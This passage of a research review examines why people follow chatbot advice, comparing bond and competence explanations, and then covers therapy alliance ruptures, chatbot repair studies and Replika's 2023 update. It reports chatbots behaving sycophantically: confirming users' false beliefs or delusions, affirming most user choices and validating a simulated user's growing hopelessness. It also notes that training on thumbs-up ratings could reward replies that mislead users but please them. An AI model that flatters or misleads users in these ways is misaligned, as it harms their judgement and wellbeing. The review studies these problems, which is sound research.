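In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read that a group of experts had found risks in the project and wanted the budget to include money for them, which would leave less for other public services. They approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They did both again after questioning an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

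The researchers wrote the assistant's arguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone, so only the presentation varied. In the warm version, the assistant praised the participant's questions and added emojis, while in the neutral version it did neither. In the tailored version, it explained the arguments in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies. For example, a nurse might have read an explanation of flood barriers that compared them to something on a hospital ward.

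Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference to these decisions.

The neutral, untailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts most. The fall was about 7.2 points smaller with warmth alone, about 7.1 points smaller with tailoring alone, and 3.6 points smaller with both, though chance could explain that last difference. The study was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. It is safer to conclude that praise and emojis didn't make the chatbot more persuasive than that they made it less persuasive.

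Participants' ratings of trust fit the competence view. Those who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the experts' budget, while emotional trust had no detectable relation to the decision. But participants gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because it had already convinced them.

No group read the same arguments on a printed sheet, so the study can't show how many people the arguments alone would have convinced. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they made their case once in writing, and participants could question only the assistant.

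The study's main limit as a test of the bond view is that participants had no time to form a bond. Half of them finished everything, including the questionnaires, in about 12 minutes. Any compliments came from an unfamiliar program, whereas Dana had spent weeks telling her assistant about her manager. Participants also had nothing to confide and lost nothing if they made a bad decision. Even the neutral assistant seemed fairly friendly to them, with an average warmth rating of 4.49 out of 7.

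### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came much closer to varying the bond itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

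The researchers made five versions of the chatbot from one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, express emotion, talk about itself and show an interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Users can't easily undo this change, though they can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction.

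Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. Participants rated the chatbot's helpfulness after each conversation, and once a week they rated how well it understood them and how much they relied on it. The table gives the average differences on 100-point scales.

| Comparison | Feeling understood | Reliance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
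| Friendlier versions against distant ones | +10.3 | +2.7 | +0.2 |
| Personal topics against policy | +3.5 | +8.6 | −4.3 |

The friendlier versions made people feel better understood without seeming more helpful. Few other studies have separated the two, because closeness and perceived competence usually rise together. The small rise in reliance is therefore the best experimental evidence that a bond has some influence apart from perceived competence.

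But the rise may have little to do with following advice. The reliance score combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it had provided. Someone could have scored higher just by wanting to talk to the chatbot more, even if they ignored its advice.

The topic made a much larger difference. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, even though they found it less helpful and felt only slightly better understood. By the fourth week, the gap in reliance had grown to 10 points. Neither closeness nor perceived competence explains this well. A simpler explanation is that talking about a troubled marriage gives people something to act on and a reason to come back, which talking about pensions policy mostly does not.

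Two other results complicate the loop in Dana's story, in which feeling understood leads her to confide more and then to ask for advice. People's sense of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although people noticed the memory. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendlier version thought it more personalised.

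Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly version and lower with the friendliest one. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become friendlier over time. The typical 2025 model was closer to the moderately friendly version than to the extremes.

### Advice people say they followed

In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75% of people reported following GPT-4o's personal advice. In a control group that chatted with the same model about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice two to three weeks later. That leaves a difference of about 16 percentage points to explain. The high figure for hobbies suggests that much of a chatbot's advice is easy to follow, or that people readily tell researchers they followed it.

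People with serious problems followed the advice nearly as often as others. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following it, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. This is worrying, since one might hope people would check advice more carefully when more depends on it. However, an AI model judged the stakes from the transcripts, and few people received very high-stakes advice.

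Luettgau and colleagues also varied how much the chatbot knew about the user. Access to personal details raised the rate at which people reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This may be because advice that takes account of someone's age, work and circumstances is easier to follow, though a supporter of the bond view could say that people felt known.

The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues gives some reason to prefer the second explanation. Participants noticed when the chatbot had personal information about them, but this did not make them feel closer to it. Closeness and advice-taking rose together, but the researchers did not test whether one led to the other. They could learn more by checking whether people who felt unusually close to the chatbot on one day took more of its advice the next.

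Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour. After the last session, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Those who had used a personalised version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Five days of conversations with a personalised chatbot had not made them noticeably less critical of it, at least on a trivial task.

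### Trust without a change in behaviour

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice on a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group didn't discuss it with anyone.

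People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 standard deviations or more on each. But those who had talked to ChatGPT decided to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of the differences between these amounts was statistically significant. Each group had about 140 decision-makers, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few pounds.

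When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The similar advice helps explain the similar donations. But people who trusted ChatGPT more should still have moved closer to its suggestion, and on average there was no sign that they did. Someone who saw only the trust ratings would have concluded that ChatGPT had far more authority than a fellow participant.

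Neither Maier and colleagues nor Luettgau and colleagues tested a long relationship. Each participant had a single conversation, which lasted about four minutes in the first study and 20 minutes in the second. Both studies give further reason to be cautious about people's own reports, which the longer studies mostly rely on.

### What users hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how people defer to a chatbot in ordinary use (*Who's in Charge?*). Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team used Claude models to screen, grade and summarise the conversations.

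The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Following advice does not by itself meet this definition. A patient who defers to a good doctor is not disempowered, although the doctor's position creates the potential for harm. The researchers mainly measured that potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values.

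| Type of potential | When it arises | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | The user systematically relies on it to decide what is right |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve their values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

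Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common type, occurring at that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types each occurred in more than one in 10,000. Personal subjects carried more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with under 1% for software development. These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many users are affected.

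Sharma and colleagues also looked for "authority projection", in which users treat the chatbot's judgement as superior to their own. In severe cases, users asked permission for basic decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". Some called Claude "Master", but users more often treated it as an expert or mentor. These phrases are illustrations from the summaries and may not be users' exact words. The category is imperfect because the grading model also flagged conversations in which users made Claude address *them* as master.

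Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent Claude's wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers called authority projection, attachment, dependence and vulnerability "amplifying factors", which they thought might make harm more likely without being harmful themselves. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner.

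The potential for disempowerment mostly rose as these factors became more severe. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, these signs were more common when users were more attached to Claude or gave it more authority. Attachment and authority were more strongly associated with signs of harm than dependence or vulnerability were.

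This fits the bond view, but it doesn't show that attachment caused the harm. Nobody randomly assigned users to become attached, and a collapsing marriage, for example, could lead someone both to cling to a chatbot and to make rash decisions. The method could also have produced some of the association. The researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and an attached user is probably more likely to come back and report what happened. The same model also graded both attachment and harm from the same text, so a very emotional transcript might have raised both scores.

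The grades are approximate. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, perhaps because they did not know it was false. Users who had acted against their own values gave lower ratings than average, and many expressed regret. Training a model directly on such ratings could therefore reward replies that mislead people but please them.

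Anthropic's training does not use these ratings alone. The researchers tested one of the company's preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer, on 360 invented conversations. The model did not strongly favour disempowering replies, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

### Whether agreement is authority

Much of what looks like deference in the Claude conversations began with the user's own beliefs. When a conversation risked distorting someone's view of reality, Claude had most often validated what they already believed, and they then built on its reply. Similarly, a user who has half decided to resign, and does so after the assistant agrees, may be following their own view, which the assistant endorsed.

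A chatbot's endorsement seems to affect people's judgement. In the 800-person live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, users of an agreeable chatbot rated themselves more in the right than users of a critical one did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They also rated themselves about half a point less willing to make amends.

The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Nobody talked to a neutral version, so the comparison doesn't show which chatbot influenced people. The critical one may have produced much of the difference by persuading people that they were wrong. That would be better evidence of authority, because people are usually easier to persuade that they were right.

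In another experiment, the researchers gave 804 people an imagined conflict and varied the reply's verdict and tone. A warm, informal reply had no more effect on people's judgement of who was right than a machine-like one. In a third experiment, it made no difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply, but the agreeable reply had more effect on people who thought its author was objective.

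This fits the bond view less well than the competence view, which includes seeming to have no stake in the answer. Agreeing with users does not seem to damage that impression. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* also reports that users of the agreeable chatbot called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as users of the critical one did.

In the advice conversations studied by Maier and colleagues, participants seem to have influenced ChatGPT more than it influenced them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested giving an average of only £36.70. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%.

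An endorsement can still carry authority. Suppose Dana would never hand in her notice unless someone she respected approved, and she resigns an hour after the assistant approves. Resigning was her idea, but she acted on the assistant's word. To tell whether she was deferring to it, we would need to know what she would have done if it had advised her to stay.

There is also evidence that people follow chatbot advice they weren't already inclined to take. Most of those who had approved the flood budget reversed their decision after talking to an assistant that argued against it. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, while the chatbot's overall sycophancy score had no clear relation to whether they followed it. When the researchers later examined the parts of that score separately, they found that people followed advice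 more often when the chatbot flattered them more. But they had not planned this analysis, and the chatbot may have given more praise to people who were already keen to change.

Warmth and agreement are also hard to separate. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* in 2026, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If people follow a warm commercial chatbot more readily than a plain one, they may be responding to its agreement more than to any bond. A fair test would need a warm chatbot that disagrees with its users as often as the plain one does.

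### What each view can claim

Supporters of the bond view can point to the extra reliance in the month-long trial and to the association between attachment and harm among Claude users. They can also fairly argue that the experiments in which warmth made no difference did not test a bond. But nobody has yet shown that feeling close to a chatbot makes people take advice they would otherwise have rejected.

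The competence view has better support from experiments on advice. Plain arguments from an unfamiliar assistant turned most people against the experts' recommendation, and their decisions were associated with how competent they thought the assistant was. But perceived competence can't be the whole explanation. Maier and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT much more rational than a human adviser but gave about the same amount. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people relied more on the chatbot when discussing personal matters, although they rated it less helpful.

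People who deny that a chatbot can take part in an alliance don't predict how often users will follow its advice. But ChatGPT's advice on donations supports their complaint about goal mirroring, although a human adviser who would themselves give everything to charity might also suggest £37 out of tact.

### Testing the same advice from a familiar and an unfamiliar chatbot

A longer randomised study could separate these explanations. Participants would use either a friendly or a plain chatbot for a month, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Both chatbots would be equally willing to disagree with users. Within each group, the researchers would vary how often the chatbot was right about small matters that users could check, such as train times.

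At the end, everyone would face a real choice with some money at stake and say which way they leaned. They would then read advice to choose the other option, so that nobody could follow it merely by keeping to their own view. Half would receive the advice from the chatbot they knew, and half would receive the same words from one they had never used. The researchers could then calculate:

effect of the bond = (familiar friendly chatbot − unfamiliar chatbot) − (familiar plain chatbot − unfamiliar chatbot)

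Each term is the percentage of people who follow the advice. Each group needs its own comparison with an unfamiliar chatbot, because a month with a friendly one might change how people see chatbots in general. Kirk and colleagues found that this experience made people somewhat more inclined to believe AI is conscious.

The bond view predicts a clearly positive result. The competence view predicts a result near zero and a much larger difference between chatbots with good and bad records. If people followed the unfamiliar chatbot just as often as either familiar one, neither a bond nor a record would explain much, and the reasons in the advice would probably matter most.

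Such a study would have to be large. The comparison involves four groups, so for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the rule of thumb becomes:

people per group ≈ 32 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (effect)²

Here *p* is the share who follow the advice. If *p* is about 57%, as in the flood experiment, detecting an effect of 10 percentage points would take almost 800 people in each group, or about 3,100 altogether. Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 for their two trials, so a trial of that size is feasible. Detecting an effect of five points would take about 12,500 people.

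Ethics would also limit the choices researchers could use. They could ask people to choose between two reasonable savings accounts, but they could not assign people at random to be advised to leave their jobs. Even a very good trial would therefore leave some doubt about whether its result holds for a decision like Dana's.

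## How strain arises in a conversation and whether chatbots can repair it

People sometimes go along with advice they privately disagree with because arguing would be awkward. In therapy, this can be a sign of a rupture, which is a strain or breakdown in the alliance. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) also uses the term for minor tensions that client and therapist barely notice.

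A rupture can affect any part of the alliance in Bordin's model. A client who wants quick relief from panic attacks may clash with a therapist who thinks the goal should be insight. A client and therapist who share a goal may still disagree about tasks, for instance when the client wants to go over the past and the therapist keeps to present problems. The client may also feel patronised, which strains the bond.

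Patients' own reports miss many ruptures. Safran and colleagues describe research by Sommerfeld and others on 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported a rupture in 42% of sessions, while observers who read the transcripts found signs of one in 77%. The two sets of judgements were not significantly related. Patients may not recognise a strain, or may not want to admit it. Most research on chatbots relies on users' own ratings, so it probably misses ruptures too.

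### Withdrawal and confrontation

Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran, who wrote about ruptures from the 1990s onwards, described two ways clients show strain. A client may move away from the therapist or the work of therapy (withdrawal) or move against them (confrontation). Some ruptures combine the two.

The Rupture Resolution Rating System, which Safran and Muran developed with Catherine Eubanks, defines 14 signs of rupture, called markers, for observers to look for in a session. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, grouped the markers into six categories when they compared chatbots with mental health experts:

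| Type of rupture | Category | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Disengagement | Falls silent or gives minimal answers |
| Withdrawal | Avoidance | Talks in abstractions, tells stories that lead away from the work, or denies an obvious feeling |
| Withdrawal | Incongruence | Defers to the therapist to avoid conflict, or shows feelings that don't match the words |
| Withdrawal | Self-directed negativity | Sinks into self-criticism or hopelessness that shuts the therapist out |
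| Confrontation | Control | Rejects the therapist's suggestion, defends against perceived criticism, or puts pressure on the therapist |
| Confrontation | Dissatisfaction | Complains about the therapist, the activities, the arrangements or the lack of progress |

Observers have to judge a behaviour by its effect on the conversation. A short answer counts as withdrawal only if it shuts down the therapist's attempt to engage the client, and a very talkative client may be withdrawing if their stories prevent the therapist from engaging them.

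The system also lists ten repair strategies. Four deal with the immediate difficulty: the therapist clears up a misunderstanding, changes the task or goal, explains its purpose, or steers the client back to the work. Another four explore what happened: the therapist invites the client to talk about their reaction to the therapist or the therapy, admits a part in the problem, describes their own experience of the conversation, or accepts that the client has reason to be guarded. The remaining two link the rupture to a wider pattern, either between client and therapist or in the client's other relationships.

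Safran and Muran thought the deeper repairs followed a typical course. The therapist stops the task and turns to what has just happened. A withdrawn client then admits to some discomfort, usually with hedging, and often takes it back a moment later with something like "it's fine". The therapist does not let the matter end there. The repair is complete when the client says directly what they disliked or want instead. With a confrontational client, it is complete when the client can talk about the hurt or need behind the complaint. In 2011 Safran and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for this sequence came from small samples and that no independent team had replicated it.

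### Whether repair improves outcomes

Patients who repair a rupture with their therapist tend to do better than patients who don't. The main meta-analysis (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2018) covered 11 studies and 1,314 patients, according to a later chapter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019). The correlation between repair and outcome was 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.47, according to the review *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*. Repair is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in outcome, about the same share as the alliance as a whole.

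The correlation doesn't establish that repair improved outcomes, because patients who are already improving may find it easier to make up with their therapist. Studies that train therapists in repair test this more directly, and their results are weaker. In 2011 Safran and colleagues pooled seven studies with control groups and found a correlation of only 0.15 between such training and patients' outcomes. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that a later meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect.

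Some patients may not need therapists to focus on repairing ruptures. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano & Muran, 2024) proposes that therapists assess how each patient tends to handle ruptures with other people. Repair would then be the main work of treatment for some patients, an addition for others, and no part of it for the rest. Zilcha-Mano and Muran have not yet tested this proposal.

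### The client who defers without agreeing

One of the 14 markers, deference, bears directly on authority. A deferential client complies too readily, which avoids conflict but makes it hard for the therapist to know what the client thinks. The client with the thought diary came close to this, but had openly called the diary silly, which gave the therapist something to ask about.

Safran and colleagues describe a harder case. Liz, 26, had a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. She seemed receptive to therapy and talked about important things. Her therapist gradually noticed that he was asking one concrete question after another to keep the conversation running smoothly, and he began to doubt that she was really engaged.

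The therapist told his patient what he had noticed, and said he worried that his questions were getting in the way of what mattered to her. She asked what he thought. When he pointed out that each of them was asking the other to lead, she answered, "You're the doctor." They then discussed how important it was to her to know exactly what he wanted, so that she wouldn't disappoint him. In the next session she talked about following men's lead, giving them what they wanted and resenting it afterwards.

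Liz gave her therapist plenty of authority, but their alliance was weaker than it looked. A researcher who counted how often she followed his suggestions might have mistaken her frequent deference for trust. She may have done what he wanted without believing he was right. Researchers who study advice-taking can't distinguish compliance from belief unless they also ask people, preferably in private, what they thought of the advice.

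The same behaviour can easily look like success in a conversation with an assistant. Suppose the assistant suggests that Dana ask her manager for a weekly meeting. She thinks this is hopeless, but it is late and she doesn't want to explain why, so she types, "Okay, you're right, I'll do that." The assistant praises the decision and drafts an agenda. If asked to rate the reply, she may press thumbs up because it was quick and kind. Judging by her words, her rating and any count of accepted suggestions, the conversation would appear to have gone well. A therapist might notice that her voice was flat, or could ask the following week whether the meeting took place.

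An alliance questionnaire might not reveal the problem either. Researchers who study human therapy often treat a drop in a client's alliance score as a rupture. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* that this method can miss withdrawal and ruptures that the client and therapist repair within the session.

It is unclear how often people appease a chatbot. They have less reason to fear disappointing a program than a person, and they can leave whenever they like. But some users asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions, so at least a few people behave as though its approval matters.

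### How constant agreement prevents repair

Sycophantic assistants rarely provoke open conflict, because they rarely oppose the user. Cadena and colleagues argue that users lose something valuable as a result. Therapists of most schools question a client's beliefs or habits at some point. The client's existing bond with the therapist helps them tolerate the disagreement, and repairing the strain can strengthen the alliance.

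If Dana told a therapist that her manager hated her, the therapist might ask how that fitted with the manager's friendly answer to her email. Dana might snap that the therapist was taking the manager's side. The therapist could then ask how the question had felt, admit raising it too abruptly, and return to it once Dana felt listened to. An assistant that simply agrees about the manager spares Dana an unpleasant moment, but she doesn't get to consider the evidence against her belief or learn that she can be angry with a helper and still work with them.

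The research does not show that people benefit from ruptures. Babl and colleagues pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that more frequent or intense ruptures went with worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.21), though they note that poor progress could be causing the ruptures. The 2018 meta-analysis compared patients with repaired and unrepaired ruptures, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without a rupture. Sycophancy may harm users more by keeping useful challenges from them than by depriving them of the experience of repair.

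Users can withdraw and conversations can deteriorate even without open disagreement. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) had a language model play distressed users in conversations with three small, open mental health chatbots, while a search program steered the conversations towards failures. The search found 67 harmful paths. In the most common type, with 19 paths, the chatbot kept validating the user's feelings without offering another way to see them or cope with them. In their example, the user starts out low and becomes much more hopeless by the twelfth message, while the chatbot calls the feelings understandable and valid.

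Hopelessness that rules out the possibility of help is a marker of withdrawal, so the chatbot was agreeing with a user who was giving up on the conversation, even though each reply might seem kind in isolation. The search program was designed to find failures, so its counts don't measure how often they occur. The chatbots were also far weaker than current assistants. Chandra and colleagues also state that chatbots lack a genuine capacity for repair, but they did not test this.

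The experts whom Lee and colleagues interviewed disagreed about sycophancy. One thought it helped because the situation needed validation. Others wanted the chatbot to challenge the user later, and one felt that a system that treats everything as right "is not listening". Another said that being too agreeable could itself cause a rupture.

### Naming a rupture and repairing it

Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each about five turns long. Fourteen contained one marker from the rating system, and seven contained two. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, all in reasoning mode, to identify the rupture in each conversation. They also interviewed 22 mental health experts, including several trainees, who each worked through seven of the conversations.

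All three models chose the intended category every time, while the experts did so in 113 of 154 responses (73.4%). Gemini identified the exact marker in all 21 conversations, Claude in 20 and ChatGPT in 19. The experts identified it in 55.8% of their responses.

The task seems to have tested knowledge of the rating system as much as skill with clients, so the results don't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. The researchers wrote the conversations to fit the system's definitions and included those definitions in the models' prompt. Experts who knew the system well or moderately well matched the intended category in 80.2% of responses, against 63.5% for the other experts, while years of clinical experience made no detectable difference.

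Some of the intended answers may also be wrong, or at least debatable. One conversation was meant to show a user defending themselves against the chatbot, but all seven experts who read it saw minimal responses instead. Experts also pointed to missing information. One said that short answers might be normal for a particular client, and another couldn't tell whether a client who called a family fight funny was being sarcastic.

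Still, the models could recognise deference when asked to look for ruptures, and they chose the right category in both conversations that contained it. So if an assistant missed Dana's reluctant "okay", it might be able to detect such deference but never have been told to check for it by its developer.

The repairs were less impressive. For each conversation, each model chose the strategy it judged best from the ten and wrote the chatbot's next reply in one sentence. The experts rated these replies from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective). Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but these differences were not reliable overall. The average across all 462 ratings was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

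Choosing a label is easier than writing a repair, partly because the evidence is already on the page and there is an intended answer. Whether an apology was the right move depends on what the client says next, and the same words can be helpful to one person and presumptuous to another. Several experts thought the replies were reasonable first moves. Their most common complaint was that the models went too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. They also said the replies assumed feelings the user hadn't mentioned, and that many sounded scripted.

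Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), who looked for clinical consensus on how to handle ruptures, give some support to the complaint about haste. In their study, techniques aimed at changing the client received lower ratings for use during a rupture but good ratings for later sessions.

The models also relied on fewer strategies than the experts, who used all ten between them. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. ChatGPT accepted the user's guardedness in ten and invited the user to talk about their reaction in seven. Claude varied more, using eight of the ten strategies, and most often admitted the chatbot's part in the problem. The experts usually said they would first validate the client's reaction, then ask open questions, explain the purpose of the work and finally adjust it together with the client.

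Gemini's habit of changing the task is the most worrying for a deferential user, because nobody learns why the user was reluctant. But changing the task is a legitimate strategy, and sometimes the original task is a bad idea.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had to pick one strategy and write one sentence, while the experts could describe several steps. Nobody rated replies written by experts, so we don't know whether a human's single sentence would have scored above 3. The experts also knew that the replies came from AI, and eight of the 22 had a negative or very negative view of AI in counselling. Hatch and colleagues' raters gave lower scores to replies they believed ChatGPT had written, so knowing the source may have lowered the scores here too.

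### A simulated client with a hidden alliance state

Testing whether a repair works requires following the conversation beyond a single reply. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulation called ALLY. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played both the counsellor and the client in 228 simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

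Each simulated client has a hidden alliance state, which can be intact, slightly ruptured, seriously ruptured or under repair. The state determines how openly the client engages. The counsellor sees only the client's intake form and the conversation, and so must detect strain from the client's words.

One client, Marcus, is 39 and enjoys films, but he fears that cinema staff will ask him to leave because he has come alone. In his hidden profile, he expects any helper who asks about this to judge him for having no company. The counsellor can safely ask for details if they explain why the details might help and let him choose how much to say, but it hurts to keep pressing after he hesitates.

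In the session, the counsellor asked Marcus for specific thoughts. He said that nothing came to mind and that he wasn't explaining it very well. The counsellor then asked about feelings or bodily sensations, and he replied, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." He hadn't complained or refused to answer. The counsellor nevertheless detected a serious rupture, paused the exercise and began a repair in four steps:

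1. **Attend.** The counsellor remarked that his answers had become shorter and asked how that part of the conversation had been for him. Marcus said he had started to feel pushed for details after saying it was hard to picture.
2. **Explore.** The counsellor would normally have asked what had bothered him. Marcus had just explained this, so the program marked the step as complete.
3. **Contribution.** The counsellor admitted to having kept asking after he said it was difficult. Marcus agreed, and added that he had begun to feel he had to give the counsellor something.
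4. **Task.** The counsellor asked what would make the questions more comfortable. Marcus wanted to choose what they talked about, and for it to be all right if he wasn't sure.

The program then revised the rest of the session. It kept the same therapeutic technique, but Marcus would now sketch his fear in a way he was comfortable with, instead of mapping out a recent episode in detail. His remark about having to give the counsellor something suggests that he might instead have invented a bodily sensation. The counsellor would then have had an answer and no obvious reason to stop.

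Something like this happened with Laura, a simulated daycare worker who wanted help with her harsh self-criticism. The counsellor asked which part of her job she would like to look at, and gave planning activities as an example. She answered, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state had already changed to a minor rupture, but the program did not detect this, and the counsellor asked what good planning looked like. Laura told it to forget it and said she was probably just bad at her job. The counsellor began a repair only after that, and she explained that they had drifted from her self-criticism to her performance at work.

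Across all sessions, the counsellor missed minor ruptures more often than serious ones:

| Result | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor ruptures detected within two turns | 95 of 117 | 81.2% |
| Serious ruptures detected within two turns | 57 of 59 | 96.6% |
| False alarms when there was no rupture | 29 of 5,635 | 0.5% |
| Serious ruptures repaired | 55 of 57 | 96.5% |

These rates mainly show that the simulation works as Chai and colleagues intended, because they wrote the rules for what hurts a client, how the client shows it and what counts as a repair. The rates don't estimate how well a chatbot would do with people. Another part of the program checked the simulated client's replies and had them rewritten if they didn't express the rupture clearly enough. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that real clients can hide a strain much better than the simulated ones.

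The rules for deferential clients are only partly reassuring. During a repair, the counsellor does not count a bare "yeah" or "it's fine" as progress. But if the client says at the first step that nothing is wrong between them, as Liz probably would have, the counsellor accepts the answer and returns to the original work.

Twenty licensed therapists judged 20 episodes of rupture and repair, with five rating each episode. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant moderately plausible or appropriate and 4 meant plausible or appropriate, the clients' ruptures averaged 3.72, the plans for repair 3.52, and the counsellor's handling of them 3.54. Of the ratings of the counsellor's handling, 53% were 4 or 5. These are respectable scores for a simulation, but the therapists did not rate any human repairs for comparison.

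Chai and colleagues also ran 100 of the client profiles with the repair steps switched off. The average score for counselling quality fell from 4.84 to 4.22 on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-6 Luna played both client and counsellor and also gave the scores, so they are weak evidence that the repairs would help a person.

### Ruptures with real users

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues observed a rupture between a real user and a chatbot. Lee and colleagues say further work must establish whether their results extend to live conversations, where ruptures can develop over many turns. ALLY covers single sessions, so it can't show whether Marcus would have come back or trusted the counsellor more the next time.

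Xu's diary study describes some real ruptures, such as the one over Wysa's list of hotlines. But interviews about memorable moments probably pick up obvious failures more often than the quiet withdrawal that observers find in therapy transcripts. To study both, researchers would need to follow people for weeks, rate their conversations for markers of strain and ask them separately what they had held back. They would also need to distinguish strain that begins in the conversation from breaks that a company causes by changing the chatbot.

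People who stop using the chatbot would be the hardest to study and perhaps the most important. Safran and colleagues describe research on human therapy in which patients who failed to resolve early ruptures were more likely to drop out. Most of Clare's early users dropped out of the follow-up study, and nobody knows how many left because of something the chatbot said.

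## When the company changes or withdraws the chatbot

A company can disrupt a user's relationship with a chatbot from outside the conversation by changing the chatbot's personality, retiring the model the user has come to know, or making it end certain conversations. The chatbot may apologise, but only the company can undo the change. Outside parties can also disrupt human therapy, as when a clinic closes or an insurer stops paying, but they cannot change a therapist's personality overnight.

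### Replika's change of personality

Replika is a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In early 2023, roughly half its users were in a romantic relationship with it, and subscribers could have sexual conversations with it. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka removed the sexual feature worldwide without warning users. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

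*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. Positive posts rose from 24 a day before the update to 60 a day after it, while negative posts rose from 23 to 141. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of them read 100 posts that software had classed as sad and found that 40 of the posts linked the sadness to losing the companion.

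Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, but that was still only 0.65% of posts. Five times as many posts mentioned a refund, so some of the anger came from customers who had lost something they had paid for.

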